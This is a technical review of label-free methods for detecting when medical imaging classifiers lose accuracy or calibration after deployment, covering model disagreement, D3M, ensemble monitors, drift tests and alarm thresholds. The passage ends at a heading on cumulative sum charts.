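A second model can expose a confident error by giving a different answer, but not if it makes the same error. Suppose a classifier predicts "no pneumothorax" with a confidence of 0.97 for a radiograph from a new scanner. We can't tell from the confidence alone whether the training images were also compatible with the opposite answer. If another network, trained on the same images from a different random start, predicts a pneumothorax, the training images were compatible with both answers, and one of the networks is wrong.

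Now suppose blur has erased the pleural line. Both networks detect no line and predict "no pneumothorax", so their agreement isn't evidence that the patient is healthy. Networks trained alike often share such errors because they learned to rely on the same features.

For a yes-or-no finding, two networks disagree on an image exactly when one is right and the other wrong. If their error rates are $e_1$ and $e_2$, and both are wrong on a share $s$ of the images, the disagreement rate is

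$$d = e_1 + e_2 - 2s, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{e_1+e_2}{2} = \frac{d}{2} + s$$

The average error is therefore at least half the disagreement rate, however the images have changed. A hospital can't observe the shared errors $s$ without diagnoses, as in these invented cases.

| Images | Error rate of each network | Both wrong | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| New scanner | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
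| Blur | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.06 |

With the new scanner, disagreement doubles along with the error rate. With blur, the error rate also doubles, but disagreement falls.

### When disagreement equals error

In the first two rows, disagreement equals the error rate because the networks share exactly half their errors. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that real networks come close to this equality. They trained copies of one network on 10,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Copies that differed only in their random starting weights had an average test error of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of the test images. Copies trained on separate sets of pictures had an average test error of 34.1% and disagreed on 35.4%.

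Jiang and colleagues proved that the two rates are equal on average if the ensemble, meaning all the networks that the training procedure could produce, is calibrated. The ensemble's probability of disease for an image is the share of networks that predict disease. Take 100 images for which that share is 0.80. Two randomly chosen networks disagree on such an image with probability $2 \times 0.80 \times 0.20 = 0.32$. If the ensemble is calibrated, 80 of the images show disease. A random network is wrong on 20% of these and on 80% of the other 20, so its error rate is

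$$0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.20 \times 0.80 = 0.32$$

The same calculation works for any other share, so the equality holds over all the images together. It holds however the images have changed since training, as long as the ensemble is calibrated on the new ones.

If only 60 of the 100 images show disease, the networks still disagree on 32% of them, but the error rate rises to 44%. Jiang and colleagues also proved that the difference between error and disagreement can't exceed a calibration error that they define over all the classes. This limit can be loose. It was 0.098 for the copies with different starting weights, while the actual difference was 0.030.

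They trained networks on one style of image (photographs, paintings, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on the others, using the same seven kinds of object throughout. For networks pretrained on a large photograph collection, disagreement roughly matched error in nine of the 12 transfers. The exceptions were photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches and sketches to photographs.

### The argument is circular

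Kirsch and Gal (2022) object in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that a user has to know whether the ensemble is calibrated on the new data, and checking this requires labels. Anyone with those labels can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues concede the point in the final version of their paper.

Kirsch and Gal also show that the average disagreement is just the error rate that the ensemble predicts for itself. If $p_k(X)$ is the ensemble's probability for class $k$, then

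$$E[\text{disagreement}] = E\Big[1-\sum_k p_k(X)^2\Big]$$

In the example, this is $1 - 0.80^2 - 0.20^2 = 0.32$. The formula works equally well with a single network's probabilities, so disagreement estimates accuracy in much the same way as average confidence does.

A hospital that uses one network can still check it against others to detect both lost accuracy and overconfidence, provided that the ensemble has stayed better calibrated than the deployed classifier. Suppose the classifier has a mean confidence of 0.95 on the target images but disagrees with similarly trained networks on 20% of them. Taking disagreement as the error rate gives an accuracy of 0.80 and a confidence gap of 0.15. Average confidence would have given a gap of zero, because it uses the mean confidence itself as the accuracy estimate.

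That condition is doubtful under distribution shift. Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on the CIFAR-10 test set and on CINIC-10, which adds images of the same classes from another collection. They started with the images on which the networks agreed most, then added images on which they disagreed more. Calibration error rose on both test sets and was higher on CINIC-10. The theoretical guarantee therefore weakens as disagreement grows, which is when a hospital would want to rely on it.

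But the difference between actual error and disagreement levelled off in the same experiment, and actual error rose almost linearly with disagreement. Disagreement may therefore be a useful alarm even where it is a biased estimate of the error rate. The theory doesn't explain this pattern, and neither paper tested it on medical images.

### Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, built an alarm of this kind, called D3M. It uses one network with a Bayesian last layer, which gives each logit a bell curve of plausible values instead of a single number. The classifier's prediction is the class with the highest probability averaged over those curves. The monitoring then works as follows:

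1. The developer draws a batch of $m$ images from held-out source data and notes the predicted class of each. No diagnoses are necessary at this stage.
2. For each image, the program draws logits from the bell curves, divides them by a temperature, converts them into probabilities and picks a class at random with those probabilities. It repeats this $K$ times for the whole batch and keeps the largest share of images on which the drawn class differs from the predicted one.
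3. The developer repeats both steps for many batches and stores the resulting list of maximum disagreement rates. The hospital needs this list and the network, but not the training images.
4. After deployment, the program computes the same maximum for $m$ unlabelled images. It raises an alarm if the result is at or above the $1-\alpha$ quantile of the list, where $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate that the hospital accepts.

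Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.10 and each batch has 20 images. If a tenth of the source batches had a maximum of 0.30 or more, a new batch with a maximum of 9 out of 20, or 0.45, sets off the alarm.

D3M is less of a second opinion than it appears, because it mostly detects falling confidence. The program draws a class for each image separately, so before it takes the maximum, the expected disagreement is one minus the average probability of drawing the predicted class. All the draws also use the same features. If blur hides a pleural line and the bell curve stays narrow and far below zero, nearly every draw will agree with the wrong prediction. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the draws lack diversity, and added the temperature and the random choice of class to increase it.

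When the new images come from the same distribution as the source images, the quantile keeps the false-alarm rate near $\alpha$. Nguyen and colleagues also prove a guarantee for images that have changed harmlessly, but it covers an idealised D3M that searches all models with low error on the source data. That search makes sense because, if the correct classifier is one of those models, any rise in the deployed classifier's error is also a rise in its disagreement with the correct one.

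The guarantee requires a rule that assigns one diagnosis to each image and stays the same after deployment. Blur breaks this requirement if it makes some diseased and healthy lungs look identical. A shift counts as "harmless" only if no model that does well on the source data disagrees with the classifier more often on the new images than on the old. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that most shifts fail this condition when the models are very flexible, as large networks are. The guarantee then doesn't apply, even if accuracy hasn't changed.

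The limit on false alarms is

$$\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,O\!\left(e^{-n\epsilon_0^2+d}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of labelled training images, $\epsilon_0$ is a margin for sampling error and $d$ measures how flexible the models are. If $d$ is larger than $n\epsilon_0^2$, as it easily can be for a large network, the limit is no use.

A more basic problem is that the proof that more disagreement implies lower accuracy requires a larger rise in disagreement than its own assumptions allow. Let $\kappa$ be an upper limit on how much any group's share of the images can differ between source and target. The proof requires disagreement to rise by at least $2(\kappa+\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the classifier's source error. But the images on which two models disagree are themselves a group, so disagreement can't rise by more than $\kappa$. If $\kappa$ is 0.10, the proof needs a rise of at least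 0.20, but the rise can be at most 0.10. The case for D3M therefore rests on its experiments.

Even the idealised version can miss real harm. Suppose a classifier's error rises from 6% to 10%, but another model that fits the source data already disagreed with it on 12% of the source images. If no such model disagrees with it on more than 12% of the new images, the maximum disagreement hasn't risen. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the detection rate in such cases is at most of order $\alpha$. A more accurate classifier makes such misses less likely, because it leaves less room for disagreement on the source data.

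Their test on medical images used Camelyon17, the collection of lymph node slides, with a change of hospital already known to reduce accuracy. The table gives the share of batches that set off an alarm at $\alpha = 0.10$.

| Method | 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Detectron | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.82 |
| Change in the classifier's outputs (BBSD) | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.87 |

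Detectron also uses disagreement, but it has to retrain models during monitoring, which requires the training data. D3M performed almost as well without retraining or using the training data during monitoring. However, D3M's results were much less stable on heart disease records. With 20 patients per batch, it detected the shift 25% of the time on average, and the standard deviation between runs was 28 percentage points.

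All the image tests used harmful shifts, so they can't show whether D3M was reacting to the loss of accuracy or just to a different stain. Nguyen and colleagues tested a harmless shift only on hospital records, which they identify on their project page as GEMINI, a general internal medicine dataset. The task was to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little performance in later years, and D3M seldom raised an alarm, while methods that measure any change in the data often did. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then mixed in much older ones, performance fell and D3M raised more alarms. This is encouraging, but a new scanner changes images in ways that have no equivalent in a table of patient records.

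D3M is designed to detect lost accuracy and doesn't measure calibration. It can set off an alarm when a classifier's certainty falls in step with its accuracy, even if the classifier is still calibrated, and it may miss a classifier that becomes less accurate at the same confidence. A hospital can't add D3M to a closed commercial product, because the method needs access to the network's last layer.

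### Five extra models for a brain-haemorrhage detector

*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for AI products whose inner workings can't be inspected. The ensembled monitoring model (EMM) consists of five networks of different designs, trained separately to detect bleeding in the brain on CT scans. Each network gives its own yes-or-no answer. While reading the scan, the radiologist can see what share of the networks agree with the commercial detector, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20%.

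The five networks were trained on 18,370 labelled studies from a public collection. Fang and colleagues tested them on 2,919 studies from Stanford, 1,315 of which showed a haemorrhage. One of the detectors they monitored was a commercial product cleared by the FDA, the US medical device regulator.

| Detector's answer | All five agree, correct | All five agree, wrong | Not all agree, correct | Not all agree, wrong |
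|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haemorrhage | 632 | 21 | 151 | 39 |
| No haemorrhage | 847 | 117 | 697 | 415 |

The detector was right in 91% of the studies with full agreement and 65% of the others, so agreement clearly helps predict whether the detector is right. The EMM and the detector failed together in 138 studies, which Fang and colleagues stress is only about 4% of the total, but these studies make up 23% of the detector's 592 errors. When all six models found no haemorrhage, 12% of the patients had one. Most of the shared errors involved very subtle bleeding or features that resemble bleeding, such as calcification.

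The 12% depends on how common haemorrhage is. If scans with bleeding look the same elsewhere, and so do scans without it, the counts in the table imply that a unanimous "no haemorrhage" would be wrong 6.7% of the time at a prevalence of 30%, and 0.9% of the time at 5%. Full agreement therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed probability of being right, and a hospital would have to calibrate the agreement level too.

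Fang and colleagues turn the agreement level into advice for single cases. If the detector reports a haemorrhage, full agreement means increased confidence, 60% or 80% means no change, and 40% or less means decreased confidence. If it reports no haemorrhage, only 0% agreement means decreased confidence. In that case the radiologist should disregard the detector's answer and read the scan as usual.

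They estimated the benefit by assuming that the radiologist would correct every error in the scans with decreased confidence.

| Detector's answer | Prevalence | Relative gain in accuracy | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haemorrhage | 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% |
| Haemorrhage | 15% | 11% | 0.45% |
| Haemorrhage | 5% | 38% | 0.14% |
| No haemorrhage | 30% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| No haemorrhage | 15% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
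| No haemorrhage | 5% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

A false alarm here is a needless review of a correct answer. The two percentages measure different things, so a larger gain doesn't by itself prove that the reviews are worthwhile. The warnings are most useful when the detector reports a haemorrhage in a setting where few patients have one, because many of those reports are wrong.

The EMM monitors accuracy by looking for errors in single scans. It can't check this detector's calibration because the detector returns no probability. Fang and colleagues suggest tracking the agreement levels over weeks or months to detect drift, but they did not test this. In a policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) add that the EMM's performance varied with patients' gender, age and race. A change in a hospital's mix of patients could therefore alter the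 agreement levels by affecting the outputs of the five monitoring networks as well as those of the detector.

### Learning to predict the errors

A second model can also predict how wrong the classifier is, instead of predicting the disease. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) argue in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* that this can be easier. If a classifier does badly on one group of patients, the error predictor only has to recognise that group.

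The developer runs the classifier on labelled source cases held out from its training and computes the error of each prediction. The second model learns to predict that error from the same input. Its estimates may be poor, so Amoukou and colleagues use them only to separate high-error cases from the rest.

Calibrating this selector means using further labelled cases to choose two thresholds. The first sets what counts as a high true error, and the second is the predicted error above which the selector flags a case. Suppose 100 of 1,000 cases have a high error, and the selector flags 80 cases, 65 of them correctly. It has found 65 of the 100 high-error cases, so its power is 65%, and 15 of its 80 flags are wrong, so its false discovery proportion is 19%. Amoukou and colleagues search a grid of threshold pairs and choose the pair with the highest power among those that keep the false discovery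 proportion below a set limit, such as 20%.

After deployment, the program updates the share of flagged cases with every new case. It raises an alarm when this share exceeds the source rate of high errors by more than a tolerance plus an allowance for uncertainty. The allowance is set so that false alarms stay rare however long the monitoring lasts.

This control of false alarms requires that the selector wrongly flag no larger a share of cases than it did on the source data, which was 1.5% in the example. If that holds and the selector later flags 20% of cases, at least 18.5% of all cases must have a high error, compared with 10% on the source data. A new scanner could break the assumption by adding a texture that the error predictor associates with mistakes but the classifier handles well.

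The assumption does nothing to prevent missed alarms. If blur removes the pleural line from the image of a diseased lung, the error predictor will probably predict a low error, as it learned to do for sharp images without a line.

Amoukou and colleagues tested the selector on tables of house prices, bicycle rentals, credit applications and health survey data. They left most of one group out of the main model's training data and then gradually brought it back to simulate a shift. Although the error predictors explained less than 30% of the variation in error, the selectors had a power of 40% to 90% after the shift, and false discoveries almost always stayed below 25%. The test favoured the method, however, because the error predictor apparently learned from data that still included the underrepresented group. A hospital has no examples of a fault that hasn't happened yet. A reimplementation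 of the method on chest radiographs performed weakly.

Such a monitor can detect lost accuracy or lost calibration, depending on the error it learns to predict. If the error is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one, the monitor tracks accuracy. If the error is the squared error that the Brier score averages, it may rise just because the mix of patients is harder, without any loss of calibration. To monitor calibration, a hospital would need to average the predicted chance of a correct answer over many patients and compare it with the classifier's mean confidence for those patients. For this comparison to work, the error predictor must be calibrated on the new images, whereas the selector only has to separate high errors from low ones.

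## When does a change in the images mean that the classifier is doing harm?

A change in the images is harmful only if it makes the classifier's predictions worse, and comparing images can't establish that. A drift test checks whether two sets of images come from the same distribution, so it can show that this month's radiographs differ from last year's. The cause may be a scanner that hides small findings, or just a new typeface for the lettering in the corner.

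*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that an alarm should separate harmful shifts from benign ones, and that this matters more than separating covariate shifts from prevalence shifts. A shift harms calibration when it moves the predicted probabilities away from the real frequencies of disease.

### How a drift test works

The hospital keeps a reference set of images from a period when the classifier worked well, and compares recent images with it. A network first turns each image into a short list of features, because tests on raw pixels tend to need many more images. The program then measures the difference between the two sets as a single number and calculates how often chance alone would produce a number at least that large.

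Suppose a feature has the values 1, 2 and 3 in three reference images, and 4, 5 and 6 in three recent ones. The two means differ by 3. If nothing has changed, it is arbitrary which images count as recent, so the program can shuffle them. There are 20 ways to divide six images into two groups of three, and two of them give a difference of 3. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10, which is above the usual limit of 0.05. With hundreds of images there are too many divisions to try, so the program makes, say, 999 random ones. If $b$ of them give a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

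$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+999}$$

Comparing means would miss a scanner that makes dark areas darker and bright areas brighter. A common alternative is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which uses a similarity score $\kappa$ for each pair of images. The score is 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as the features move apart:

$$\kappa(u,v) = e^{-\lVert u-v\rVert^2/\sigma}$$

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{\kappa}_{\text{reference}} + \overline{\kappa}_{\text{recent}} - 2\,\overline{\kappa}_{\text{between}}$$

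The bars denote averages over pairs within the reference set, within the recent set, and between the two. If all three averages are 0.60, the result is zero. If the average between the sets drops to 0.45 and the other two stay at 0.60, the result is 0.30.

A program can also test each feature or output separately with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With $K$ such tests, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below $0.05/K$, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%.

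*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared many combinations of features and tests on handwritten digits and small photographs. With 200 images, separate tests on the classifier's predicted probabilities detected 51% of the artificial shifts, compared with 41% for separate tests on raw pixels. The tests also flagged the standard split of the digits into training and test sets, which is supposed to be random. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right, which did the classifier no apparent harm. A small p-value is evidence that two sets of images differ, and with enough images even a slight tilt will produce one.

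### Features can move while the outputs stay put

Because a logit is a weighted sum of features, changes in the features can cancel out. If two features have weights of 2 and 1, raising the first by 1 and lowering the second by 2 changes the logit by $2 - 2 = 0$. A network with 1,024 features and five independent outputs has 1,019 independent directions in which the features can change without changing the outputs.

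Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, used this fact to test drift monitors on two chest radiograph classifiers, one trained on the CheXpert collection and the other on MIMIC-CXR. They gave both classifiers images from a third collection. They took the direction in which the features of the reference images varied most, removed every part of it that could affect an output, and added the remainder, at three sizes for each classifier, to the features of 2,000 images.

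All 18 outputs of both classifiers stayed the same to within $10^{-13}$, which follows from simple algebra. A monitor that ran MMD on the features raised an alarm for all six changes, and one that ran it on the logits raised none. The experiment also shows that the feature monitor reacts to such changes at realistic sizes, since their MMD values were within the range that ordinary image corruptions produced.

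The feature monitor could miss changes too. It used only the 64 combinations of features that varied most, and when Badea and colleagues moved the features in a direction outside those 64, it raised no alarm in six attempts.

They also made the opposite kind of change by adding the same amount to every logit, much like the software update that lowered every logit by 1. Of the six additions in two further networks, the logit monitor detected all four of the larger ones and the feature monitor detected none. So a feature monitor isn't simply a more sensitive version of an output monitor.

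### Thirty ways to spoil a radiograph

The main experiment covered five findings, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lung. Badea and colleagues changed the images in ten ways, such as adjusting the brightness, adding noise or blur, rotating the image and covering its centre. They applied each change at three severities, which gave 30 conditions, or 60 pairs of classifier and condition across two classifiers. Each alarm test compared 200 reference images with 200 changed ones.

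The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of the pairs and the logit monitor in 52%. On unchanged images, each raised one or two false alarms in 30 tests, about as many as a 5% limit should produce. In a typical condition, about 87% of the feature movement (measured as squared distance) had no effect on the five logits.

ECE rose in 38 of the 60 pairs and fell in 22. Since the feature monitor raised an alarm in all but two pairs, at least 20 of its alarms coincided with an improvement in measured calibration. Some of these improvements may be sampling noise, but a hospital that took every feature alarm as a sign of worse calibration would often have been wrong.

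Badea and colleagues then checked whether the size of a signal predicts the size of the harm. For each signal, they fitted a line relating it to the rise in Brier score, using one classifier and nine of the ten kinds of change. They tested the line on the remaining kind with the other classifier. They compared it with a baseline that always predicted the average harm in the training conditions.

The simplest signal, how far the average predicted probabilities had moved from the reference set, worked best. Predictions of the rise in Brier score made from it were off by 0.0068 on average, compared with 0.0148 for the baseline. The table gives each signal's error divided by the baseline's, so a value below 1 means a smaller error than the baseline. F1 here combines missed cases and false alarms at a fixed threshold.

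| Signal | Brier score | ECE | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement of average probabilities | 0.46 | 0.30 | 1.63 | 1.74 |
| Movement of average logits | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 1.09 |
| MMD of probabilities | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Movement of average features | 1.04 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| MMD of features | 1.11 | 1.03 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Movement of average pixels | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

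The average probabilities, the average logits and the MMD of probabilities all beat the baseline for the Brier score after a correction for multiple comparisons. The other three columns are descriptive, without significance tests. An error predictor modelled on that of Amoukou and colleagues did no better than the baseline for the Brier score, but it explained only 6% and 8% of the variation in error, so this wasn't a fair test of their method.

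The average probability did best for ECE and worst for AUROC, which makes sense, since a uniform change in the logits affects calibration but not ranking.

However, the strong result for calibration is probably due in large part to the study's design. Badea and colleagues used the same 2,000 images in every condition, so the share of diseased patients never changed. They had also calibrated the classifiers beforehand (mean ECE was about 0.012), so the average predicted probability of each finding was close to its real frequency. Any large change in that average was therefore an error. In a hospital, a similar change, such as a rise in the average probability of fluid around the lung from 0.10 to 0.15, may be a correct response to more disease.

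| What happened | Real frequency now | Average probability now | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| New image processing, same patients | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 too high |
| More patients with fluid | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 too low |

The signal is 0.05 in both cases. It is only a distance, so it doesn't show whether the probabilities are now too high or too low. If a hospital knew that prevalence had stayed the same, it could use the average probability as a fairly direct measure of calibration.

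Another limit of the study is that its two classifiers reached AUROCs of only 0.733 and 0.714, below the minimum of 0.75 that Badea and colleagues had set in advance. The protocol didn't cover this case, so they kept both classifiers and narrowed their claims. The two further networks reached 0.765 and 0.772 and gave similar results. Feature monitoring flagged 57 of 60 pairs and all six harmless feature changes, while logit monitoring flagged 36 pairs and none of the six. The average probability again predicted Brier harm best, but this time the feature signals also beat the baseline, so the ranking of the signals isn't settled. The image changes were also all synthetic, and none imitated a particular scanner or hospital.

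In the released classifiers, seven of the 18 outputs, including those for nodules and masses, had weights of practically zero. These outputs are constant whatever the image shows, so monitoring them is useless.

### When COVID-19 arrived in the radiographs

Tests on synthetic changes don't establish what happens during a real one. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) uses 239,235 chest radiographs taken between 2016 and 2020 in a three-site hospital system in Ontario. A classifier predicted 14 findings. In March 2020, hazy patches in both lungs, previously uncommon, suddenly became frequent, while patients with other complaints stayed away.

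Kore and colleagues compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from another, with a 30-day gap between the periods. They repeated the comparison as they moved both periods forward through the years, applying MMD to image features combined with classifier outputs. The test detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, both with a delay, but the classifier's AUROC hardly changed.

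Kore and colleagues conclude that performance is a poor proxy for drift. For a hospital worried about harm, it matters more that drift is also a poor proxy for performance, since a large and medically obvious change in the images came with no visible loss of discrimination. The pandemic also changed how common several findings were, which AUROC would not reflect, so calibration may still have worsened. The Brier score, their calibration measure, was not much better than the other measures at revealing drift, but it mixes calibration with discrimination. They also used software to extract diagnoses from radiology reports, a process the pandemic may have affected.

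Part of the delay may come from the small samples. In a separate experiment, a growing share of the recent images was replaced with images of male patients. With 500 images in each set, the p-value never dropped below 0.1. With 4,000, it dropped below 0.05 once the share reached 40%. Sensitivity also depended on which patients were added. A 5% share of added patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but patients over 65 required a 30% share.

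Moving the reference period forward also has a drawback. If a detector deteriorates slowly, each month's images look much like those from two months earlier, and the test may never raise an alarm.

### Two hospitals with large shifts, one with harm

*Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) tested PathGen-CLIP, a network that classifies a microscope image by comparing it with written descriptions of tumour and normal tissue. The reference set was 33,560 images from three of the hospitals that supplied the Camelyon17 slides. The new images came from two other hospitals, each with a different scanner. Guan and Zhou drew 20 batches from each of these two hospitals, with 5,000 images per batch, half of them with tumour.

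| | Hospital 4 | Hospital 5 |
|---|---|---|
| MMD, relative to normal variation in the reference set | About 25 times | About 25 times |
| Mahalanobis distance, relative to normal variation | About 130 times | About 270 times |
| Change in AUROC | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |
| Change in confidence index | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far images lie from the reference average, allowing for how much each feature normally varies. By this measure, images from the hospital where the classifier did slightly better had shifted about twice as far as images from the hospital where it failed.

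The confidence index did move in the same direction as AUROC. Guan and Zhou define it as

$$\text{CDI} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|p_i - 0.5|$$

For two classes, this index is twice the mean confidence minus 1, so it misses the same problems as mean confidence. Its agreement with AUROC also rests on only two hospitals, because each hospital's 20 batches share a scanner and staining. If the direction of the index were random, it would agree with AUROC at both hospitals one time in four.

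Guan and Zhou did not measure calibration, but their results suggest how it changed. A fall of 0.05 to 0.06 in the index corresponds to a fall of only about 0.03 in mean confidence. At hospital 4, AUROC fell by about 0.24, and the scores of tumour and normal images, which had been well separated, overlapped heavily. Accuracy very probably fell by much more than three percentage points. If so, most of the loss in accuracy appeared as a change in the confidence gap rather than as a fall in confidence, and a monitor that treated the fall in confidence as the fall in accuracy would have badly underestimated the damage.

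Requiring two different tests to agree can reduce needless alarms. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which concerns classifiers for tables of data, supplements a drift test with a second test that can cancel its alarms but never add any. The share of harmless shifts that correctly raised no alarm rose from 0.50 to 0.83. However, any such rule also misses harm that triggers only one of the tests. The paper proves that some such errors are unavoidable, because the loss of accuracy depends only on how many cases move into the region where the model makes mistakes, and no statistic computed without labels can locate that region.

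### Working out what has changed

The type of shift matters once a hospital wants to repair the probabilities. The method in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* tries to tell a prevalence shift from a covariate shift, a term it uses for changes of scanner as well as of patients. It combines output and feature tests:

1. The program compares recent and reference images with Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the outputs and an MMD test on features. If neither differs significantly after the Bonferroni correction, it reports no shift.
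2. Otherwise, it estimates the new prevalence from the outputs and discards reference images until the reference set has that prevalence.
3. It compares the features again. If the difference has gone, it reports a prevalence shift.
4. If the features still differ, it reports a covariate shift. If the outputs differed before the adjustment but no longer do, it reports a prevalence shift as well.

The features come from a separate network trained without labels on everyday photographs. Such a network keeps general image information that a disease classifier may have learned to ignore.

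The evaluation used Spanish chest radiographs from two scanners, American mammograms from six, and retinal photographs from three countries. With 1,000 chest radiographs, the feature test detected 65% of prevalence shifts and every change in scanner or in the share of women. The output tests detected 60% of shifts on average, and the combination detected nearly all. With 500 images, the program correctly identified 91% of prevalence shifts, 87% of covariate shifts and 75% of mixed shifts.

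The earlier example of two hospitals with the same histogram, one with rarer disease and one with a new scanner, shows one way the program can go wrong. It estimates a prevalence of 10% for each hospital. To match that prevalence, it keeps all 620 healthy reference images but only 69 of the 380 diseased ones.

| | Rarer disease | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| True prevalence | 10% | 38% |
| Outputs after the adjustment | Match | Match |
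| Features after the adjustment | Match | Differ |
| Program's report | Prevalence shift | Prevalence and covariate shift |

The program correctly detects that the images from the new scanner are different, which the histogram alone could not show. But it also reports a fall in prevalence that never happened. This mistake is less likely if the classifier can give more than two scores.

The third step wrongly treats the lack of a significant difference as proof that the images are otherwise the same. With few images, the test may miss a mild change of scanner, and the program then reports a pure prevalence shift. This is the most dangerous mistake, because the hospital may then correct the probabilities for a new prevalence.

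Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) tested such a correction on a pneumonia classifier in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support root cause analysis*, an earlier version of the same work. Raising the prevalence in the test set from 3% to 20% worsened calibration, and the correction restored it. Raising the share of images from one scanner from 40% to 90% also worsened calibration, but the correction then made it much worse still. The correction also failed when both changes happened together.

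### What an alarm implies about calibration

A feature alarm without an output alarm is a reason to check for a new scanner, protocol or group of patients. Badea and colleagues advise against withdrawing or recalibrating a classifier on that evidence alone. Stable outputs don't prove that the classifier is safe, though, because an output test only compares distributions. If a fault lowers the scores of 50 patients from 0.80 to 0.10 and raises the scores of 50 others from 0.10 to 0.80, the histogram stays the same. The probability of disease at a given score can also change without any change in the scores.

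| Result | What the hospital can conclude | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Features differ, outputs don't | The images have changed | Unknown; possibly unaffected |
| Outputs differ | The mix of scores has changed | Unknown; may be better, worse or the same |
| Average probability has moved and prevalence is known to be steady | The probabilities have shifted as a group | Worse, if the classifier was well calibrated before |
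| Features and outputs match after a correct adjustment for prevalence | The data are consistent with a pure prevalence shift | Worse, if that is the true cause and the classifier was calibrated before |
| Nothing differs | Any change is too small for the test, or of a kind it can't detect | Unknown |

Only two of these results point to worse calibration, and both depend on outside knowledge about how common the disease is or what else has changed. A hospital may have some of that knowledge from admission records or laboratory tests.

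## When should a monitor raise an alarm, and how can it be confirmed?

A monitor should raise an alarm when a signal has moved further than ordinary variation can explain. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, which applies industrial quality control to hospitals, separates common-cause variation, such as a run of difficult patients, from special-cause variation, such as a faulty detector. Both can lower a classifier's performance, but only special-cause variation should set off an alarm. The hospital can then confirm the alarm by getting diagnoses for a few hundred randomly chosen images.

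### Reference period, window and subgroup

Suppose a classifier processes 100 images a day, and its confidence has a mean of 0.92 and a standard deviation of 0.15 across images. The mean over a window of $n$ images has a standard error of $0.15/\sqrt{n}$. The last column gives the fall in mean confidence that a one-sided test at the 5% level detects 80% of the time.

| Window | Images | Standard error | Fall found 80% of the time |
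|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100 | 0.015 | 0.037 |
| 7 days | 700 | 0.006 | 0.014 |
| 28 days | 2,800 | 0.003 | 0.007 |

A longer window can detect smaller changes, but it detects them later. A week after confidence drops by 0.02, the 28-day mean has fallen by only 0.005. In the four clinical systems that Kopanitsa followed, shorter windows made the performance estimates more variable, especially for the systems with few cases. The standard errors above assume that each day's patients are a random sample. If weekend patients are sicker, the daily means vary more than those standard errors suggest, so a hospital should measure the spread of its daily means directly.

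The reference period should be a time when the hospital checked calibration against diagnoses, and long enough to include normal variation such as a winter of chest infections. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, note that many drift detectors instead use the average of all observations so far, including the newest. After 100 good days and 100 bad ones, that average has moved halfway to the bad level.

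Monitoring subgroups of images separately helps when a fault affects only some of them. If one scanner produces a fifth of the images and the classifier's mean confidence on them falls by 0.05, the overall mean falls by 0.01. Over 28 days, the drop is 3.5 standard errors in the overall mean and 7.9 in that scanner's mean. A fault that affects every image equally is harder to detect in the smaller group, and each additional chart can raise more false alarms.

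### Why testing every day at 5% fails

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm on one day in 20 when nothing has changed. If the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is

$$1-0.95^{30} = 0.79$$

and the hospital should expect about 18 in a year. With separate tests for 14 findings, it should expect about five a week.

A Bonferroni correction would divide the 5% by the 365 tests in a year. A daily mean would then have to fall 3.64 standard errors below the reference, instead of 1.64, to trigger an alarm. If confidence really drops by 0.015, or one standard error, the average wait for an alarm rises from four days to about eight months.

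In a simulation in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas set an ordinary confidence bound's error rate at 10%. The bound stayed within that rate when they checked it once, but soon exceeded it when they checked after every new observation. Dividing the 10% among the checks brought the overall error rate back under control, but considerably reduced the power to detect harmful shifts.

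### A cumulative sum chart on mean confidence
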